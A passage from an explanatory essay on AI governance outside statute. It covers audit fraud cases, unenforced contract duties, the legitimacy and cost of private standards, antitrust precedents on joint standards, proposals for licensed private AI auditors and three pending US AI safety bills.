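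The government alleged that Uptime Council never inspected the building. The civil case settled for $1.8 million in 2026, according to NDTV's *Indian Origin Ex-CEO Pays $1.8 Million To Resolve Case Of False Claims*. In the criminal case, the former chief executive avoided trial by agreeing to pay $1 million in restitution and a $500,000 penalty, and to do 150 hours of community service, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Data Center Company CEO to pay $1M in restitution to the SEC* (2026). The civil and criminal sums may overlap. Both cases were resolved about fourteen years after the contract began, by which time a frontier model could be long obsolete.

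The False Claims Act would not apply if Ostrey had bought a worthless report with no reason to suspect it. The FTC could still act because it doesn't have to prove intent, and the bank could still have a claim if its contract guaranteed a genuine audit. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused the start-up Delve of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sending customers to auditors who approved everything. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies relying on such reports could be liable.

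### Promises that nobody enforces

If Ostrey promises the bank that it will test the agent every quarter and then stops, usually only the bank can enforce the promise. The bank's depositors did not sign the contract and may not know it exists. The bank may accept a discount instead of going to court, and neither company has much reason to tell anyone else. Even strict safety duties in a contract can therefore go unenforced if the customer loses interest in them.

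Other duties, such as those in the White House accord, protect everyone but give no particular person a right to sue. Someone who fears that a model will help make a biological weapon has no injury to sue over until that happens. California's nuisance suit tries to solve this by letting the state sue for the whole community, but only if the attorney general chooses to bring the case.

Agencies can also decline to act, and courts rarely force them to. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the FTC to review its past orders and try to remove any that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December, the FTC set aside an order barring Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool for generating customer reviews. The FTC had a reasonable legal argument for the change, because the original complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive reviews itself or knew that its users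 would. But the FTC dropped the order because it had new leaders with different priorities, not because Rytr had won an appeal. Whistleblowers can't fully make up for a reluctant government, because the Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss a False Claims Act suit over the whistleblower's objection.

An agency that wants to act needs evidence, and the company holds most of it. In his complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

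## Is it legitimate to govern AI this way, and who gains from it?

Ostrey's bank, its insurer and the committee behind its ISO certificate have more say over how the company runs its AI agent than any member of Congress does. Defenders of this arrangement make three arguments, each partly true: AI changes faster than legislatures act, the people who understand it work for the companies, and rules tried out in practice make better statutes.

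### The case for rules without a statute

Congress has been slow to pass AI legislation. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Liu gives the example of the AI Civil Rights Act, which would require a review of AI systems before companies use them in areas such as employment and housing. Senator Ed Markey first introduced it in 2024, and it has never had a floor vote.

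Congress can write a bill quickly when its members want to. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the core of the Great American AI Act was introduced in July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks after the discussion draft came out. A statute can also leave technical details to an agency, which can update them without another vote. And private rules aren't always faster. Europe postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the standards committees were late.

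The claim about expertise is stronger. Even METR had to put staff inside Anthropic to learn how fast the company's research was moving. But the government lacks expertise partly because of choices about funding. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The July bill dropped both provisions.

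Expertise also can't settle how much danger the public should accept. Under the July bill, private auditors would have judged whether a developer's precautions were "adequate to ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". Suppose a model would speed up cancer research but has a 1-in-10,000 chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people. An engineer may be able to estimate that probability, but has no special authority to decide that the faster research is worth the risk.

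Companies had been publishing safety frameworks for two years when California made them enforceable. From this trial period, legislators knew that companies could write and use the frameworks, but they had much less evidence that the frameworks prevented harm. A trial produces that evidence only if somebody measures the results, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care.

Some supporters of self-regulation accept that it needs more than goodwill. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the White House accord largely a positive step that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues for independent bodies that check companies against published standards. Running such schemes is BBB National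 Programs' business, but it draws a useful distinction between review and accountability, since officials can learn a lot from a voluntary review without anyone having to answer for what they find.

### Who gets heard?

Unelected engineers wrote the boiler code, but it was later adopted by state legislators, whom voters could remove. No elected body votes on the bank's purchasing form or on ISO/IEC 42001.

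A federal agency making a rule must normally publish a draft, consider public comments and explain its decision, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency fails to do so. GSA followed part of this process for its AI clause, and the comments improved the text. A bank that changes its supplier questionnaire doesn't have to explain the change to the public.

Standards bodies fall in between. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits many of them, requires a balance of interests and a way to appeal. But committee work takes months of unpaid time, which a large company can spare more easily than a patients' group. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, looked at 143 members of the European committee on AI standards and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. A hospital patient whose records pass through Ostrey's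 agent has probably never heard of ISO/IEC 42001, and would have to buy a copy to read it.

One answer is that a bank may set whatever conditions it likes for its own suppliers. That seems right for Ostrey's password rules, since the bank pays for the checks and benefits from them. This argument is less convincing for a frontier model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because most of the people in danger are not the developer's customers and have no contract to bargain over.

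### What does it cost a small company?

When the Defense Department issued the rule for its CMMC security programme in 2024, it estimated that an outside assessment at Level 2, including the paperwork for the following two years, would cost a small company nearly $105,000 and a larger one about $118,000. That is roughly $2,600 per employee for a firm of 40 people and $30 for a firm of 4,000. The estimates exclude the cost of the security measures themselves.

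Statutes can also concentrate a market. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with tools such as advertising and analytics. In the week after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated, because websites mostly dropped the smaller ones.

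But purchasing departments seldom exempt small companies the way a legislature can. The bank asks Ostrey for the same ISO certificate it would ask of Microsoft, while California's S.B. 53 does not cover Ostrey. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The middle tier started at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years, and the top tier at $5 billion and $10 billion.

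Ostrey may still benefit from certification. Without a certificate to rely on, a cautious bank would probably buy from a company it already knew. Companies large enough to need an audit but too small to pay for one have the most to lose, and auditors most clearly gain.

### Do soft rules keep statutes away?

Liu warns that treating soft law as permanent leads to "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". Schiff (2026), a Californian senator, similarly argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress did nothing about social media for ten years and left the companies to regulate themselves.

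In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled an industry that cleans up just enough to persuade the public that a political fight for a stricter law isn't worth the trouble. They also found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states with more members of environmental groups, where companies had more reason to expect a law. In their model the public can gain too, because it gets cleaner air without having to fight for a law. But this depends on a believable threat of legislation. With President Trump opposed to new federal legislation, most of the pressure on AI companies has come from the states.

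Leading developers propose legislation as well as resist it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal AI governance in June, according to Lawfare, and CSIS notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models. They may gain more by shaping a law than by blocking it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that the company's bill applies only to risks of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and would in effect let only the Commerce Department stop a model. Anthropic probably didn't invent those thresholds, since S.B. 53 has similar ones.

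### When competitors write the rules together

AI companies that agree on safety rules must also consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually accept joint standards because buyers benefit from a common plug or test, but they object when a company uses the standard to shut out a rival.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned ASME's boiler code. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a device that waited briefly before cutting the fuel. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, who worked for the boiler insurer Hartford, helped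 draft a letter asking ASME whether the code allowed a delay. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote the reply. The reply, on ASME stationery, cast doubt on devices like Hydrolevel's, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying them.

The Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three because its volunteers had used the authority it gave them, even though ASME had gained nothing from the scheme. The Court described ASME as in effect an "extra-governmental agency" because so many states and cities had adopted its code.

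*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code. Indian Head made plastic tubing for electrical wires and proposed that the code allow it. Steel tubing makers recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the code and paid for them to attend its 1980 meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies argued they had only been lobbying, which antitrust law protects even when the motive is selfish. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two, because the companies had voting power inside a private body whose members included their competitors.

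Under a law Congress passed in 2004, a standards body that notifies the government of its work generally owes a successful plaintiff only actual damages, instead of three times that amount. The companies on its committees don't get this protection. If frontier developers agreed that every safe model must pass a test that only they could afford, a smaller developer could cite both cases.

An agreement among AI companies to slow down would be even harder to defend under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. It held that competitors cannot justify restricting competition by saying that competition is itself dangerous. Worried AI executives say something similar about racing their rivals.

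On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Publicly supporting the same policy doesn't usually prove an agreement, so the subscribers will probably need evidence of private coordination.

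Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Both could be right, because the antitrust risk depends on what the companies discuss. Warning each other about a new way past their safeguards carries little risk, but agreeing to delay their next models carries a lot. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

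The Justice Department can issue guidance telling companies in advance that it won't challenge a plan, but private plaintiffs can still sue, as the subscribers' suit shows. Only Congress can prevent such suits, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats, while keeping the ban on price-fixing and boycotts.

### Private auditors with a public licence

Several proposals would keep private expertise but give the government final authority. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described one in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set a required result, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that compete to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one. The private regulator would decide how to supervise its clients, and the government would take away its licence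 if its results were poor.

A company that chooses and pays its own regulator is tempted to pick a lenient one, as the factories in Gujarat were. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to notice when a private regulator is too lenient. That could work for car accidents, which are frequent enough to count, but not for rare catastrophes.

California's S.B. 813, a 2025 bill that did not pass that year, would instead have rewarded companies for getting certified. In its early form, the state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Injured people, who had no say in choosing the certifier, would therefore have borne the cost of a lenient certificate.

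The July version of the FRONTIER Act had no such shield. A new Commerce Department official would have licensed "independent verification organizations", and the largest developers would have had to hire one for continuous assessment. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to report it to the commerce secretary. The head of Fathom, which campaigns for this model, praised the prospect of "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement that Capitol Releases published. That market would have few customers, though. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are roughly five frontier labs, and suggests that the government could test their models faster and more independently itself.

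Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a single industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Mark Thomas had suggested a similar body for AI in Lawfare in April 2026. Under the plan Hassabis published on July 14, developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He wanted the body running by the end of the year. Amodei would rather have a federal agency, modeled on the aviation regulator, with the power to block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

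The White House was soon reviewing its own version, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that the SEC would oversee the body. The SEC knows little about biological weapons, but it is the only federal agency with explicit legal power to delegate to self-regulatory bodies. That power concerns securities firms, so Congress would probably have to act before AI developers could be required to join.

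| Proposal | Who approves the auditor | Who pays | What a company earns | Who can overrule the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Government licenses several; the company picks one | The company | It meets its legal duty | Government, by revoking the licence |
| California's S.B. 813, early version | Attorney general | The company | A defence against some injury lawsuits | Attorney general, by withdrawing approval |
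| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Department licenses several; the company picks one | The company | No shield from lawsuits | Commerce secretary, then the courts |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body does the vetting, under federal oversight | The industry | No legal shield unless Congress creates one | A federal agency; the SEC in the White House version |

The Constitution may require a federal overseer with real power. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. It has since accepted private bodies that work under an agency's control. FINRA, the private body that regulates brokerages, needs the SEC's approval for its rules, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that it probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI body that could bar a developer from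 releasing its model would face the same challenge.

The body Hassabis proposes could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. Without a statute behind it, such a slowdown would look much like the agreement the chatbot subscribers allege, but a statute might make it the safest legal way for competitors to stop together.

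### What the bills in Congress would change

The three bills on the table in December 2026 take different parts of current practice and make them law.

| Bill | Practice it would make law | Practice it would replace |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Outside verification of the largest developers; in the July version, also safety frameworks, yearly audits and incident reports | In the July version, improvised federal bans on dangerous models |
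| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Government clearance before release | The voluntary 30-day review |
| SAFE AI Act draft (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Safety frameworks, incident reports and evaluators inside companies | Safety limits and evaluators chosen by the developer |

The FRONTIER Act would change least for a careful developer. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version did include a detailed emergency procedure. The commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order there, and the developer could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Under such a law, Anthropic would have received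 written reasons and could have appealed when it lost Fable in June.

The July version would also have barred states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports, and it targeted laws in California, New York and Illinois. Bullock had judged an earlier draft harmful overall for this reason in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raised the same objection and added that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two. But Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July version with her, has not formally joined the new one.

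Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Private verification organisations would do the testing. The main change from the present review would be that a developer that ignored the process would break the law.

The SAFE AI Act would take the most control away from companies. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable when a model's unintended actions harmed outsiders. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs calling the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

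The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. That deals with part of the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a government limit has a much better defence than one that agreed the same limit with its rivals. This power would require a far stronger CAISI than exists now. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months.

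None of the bills would stop the bank from asking Ostrey for its ISO certificate. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.
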